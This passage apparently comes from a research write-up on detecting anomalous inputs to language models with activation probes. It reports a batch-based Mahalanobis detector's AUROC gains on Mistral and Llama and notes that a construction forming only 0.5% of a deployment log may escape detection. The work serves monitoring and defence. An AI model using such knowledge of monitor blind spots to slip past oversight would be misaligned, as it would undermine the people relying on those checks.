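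A probe builder can compute this ratio for any construction before building a flag, but a reliable estimate takes a fair number of sentences. Even if the construction has no effect, random variation produces a ratio of about 0.02 with 100 examples in each group and about 0.002 with 1,000.

Johnston and colleagues improved detection by letting the detector use the unlabelled test inputs as a batch. The method finds the direction in which the batch varies most, relative to the reference set, and gives extra weight to distance along it. Mean AUROC rose from 0.82 with plain Mahalanobis distance to 0.94 on Mistral, and from 0.74 to 0.79 on Llama. A deployed system could do the same with a log of recent inputs, and nobody would need to label them or guess which constructions will appear. But faulty answers were common in the test batches, and a construction that makes up 0.5% of the log would add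 much less variance for the method to find.
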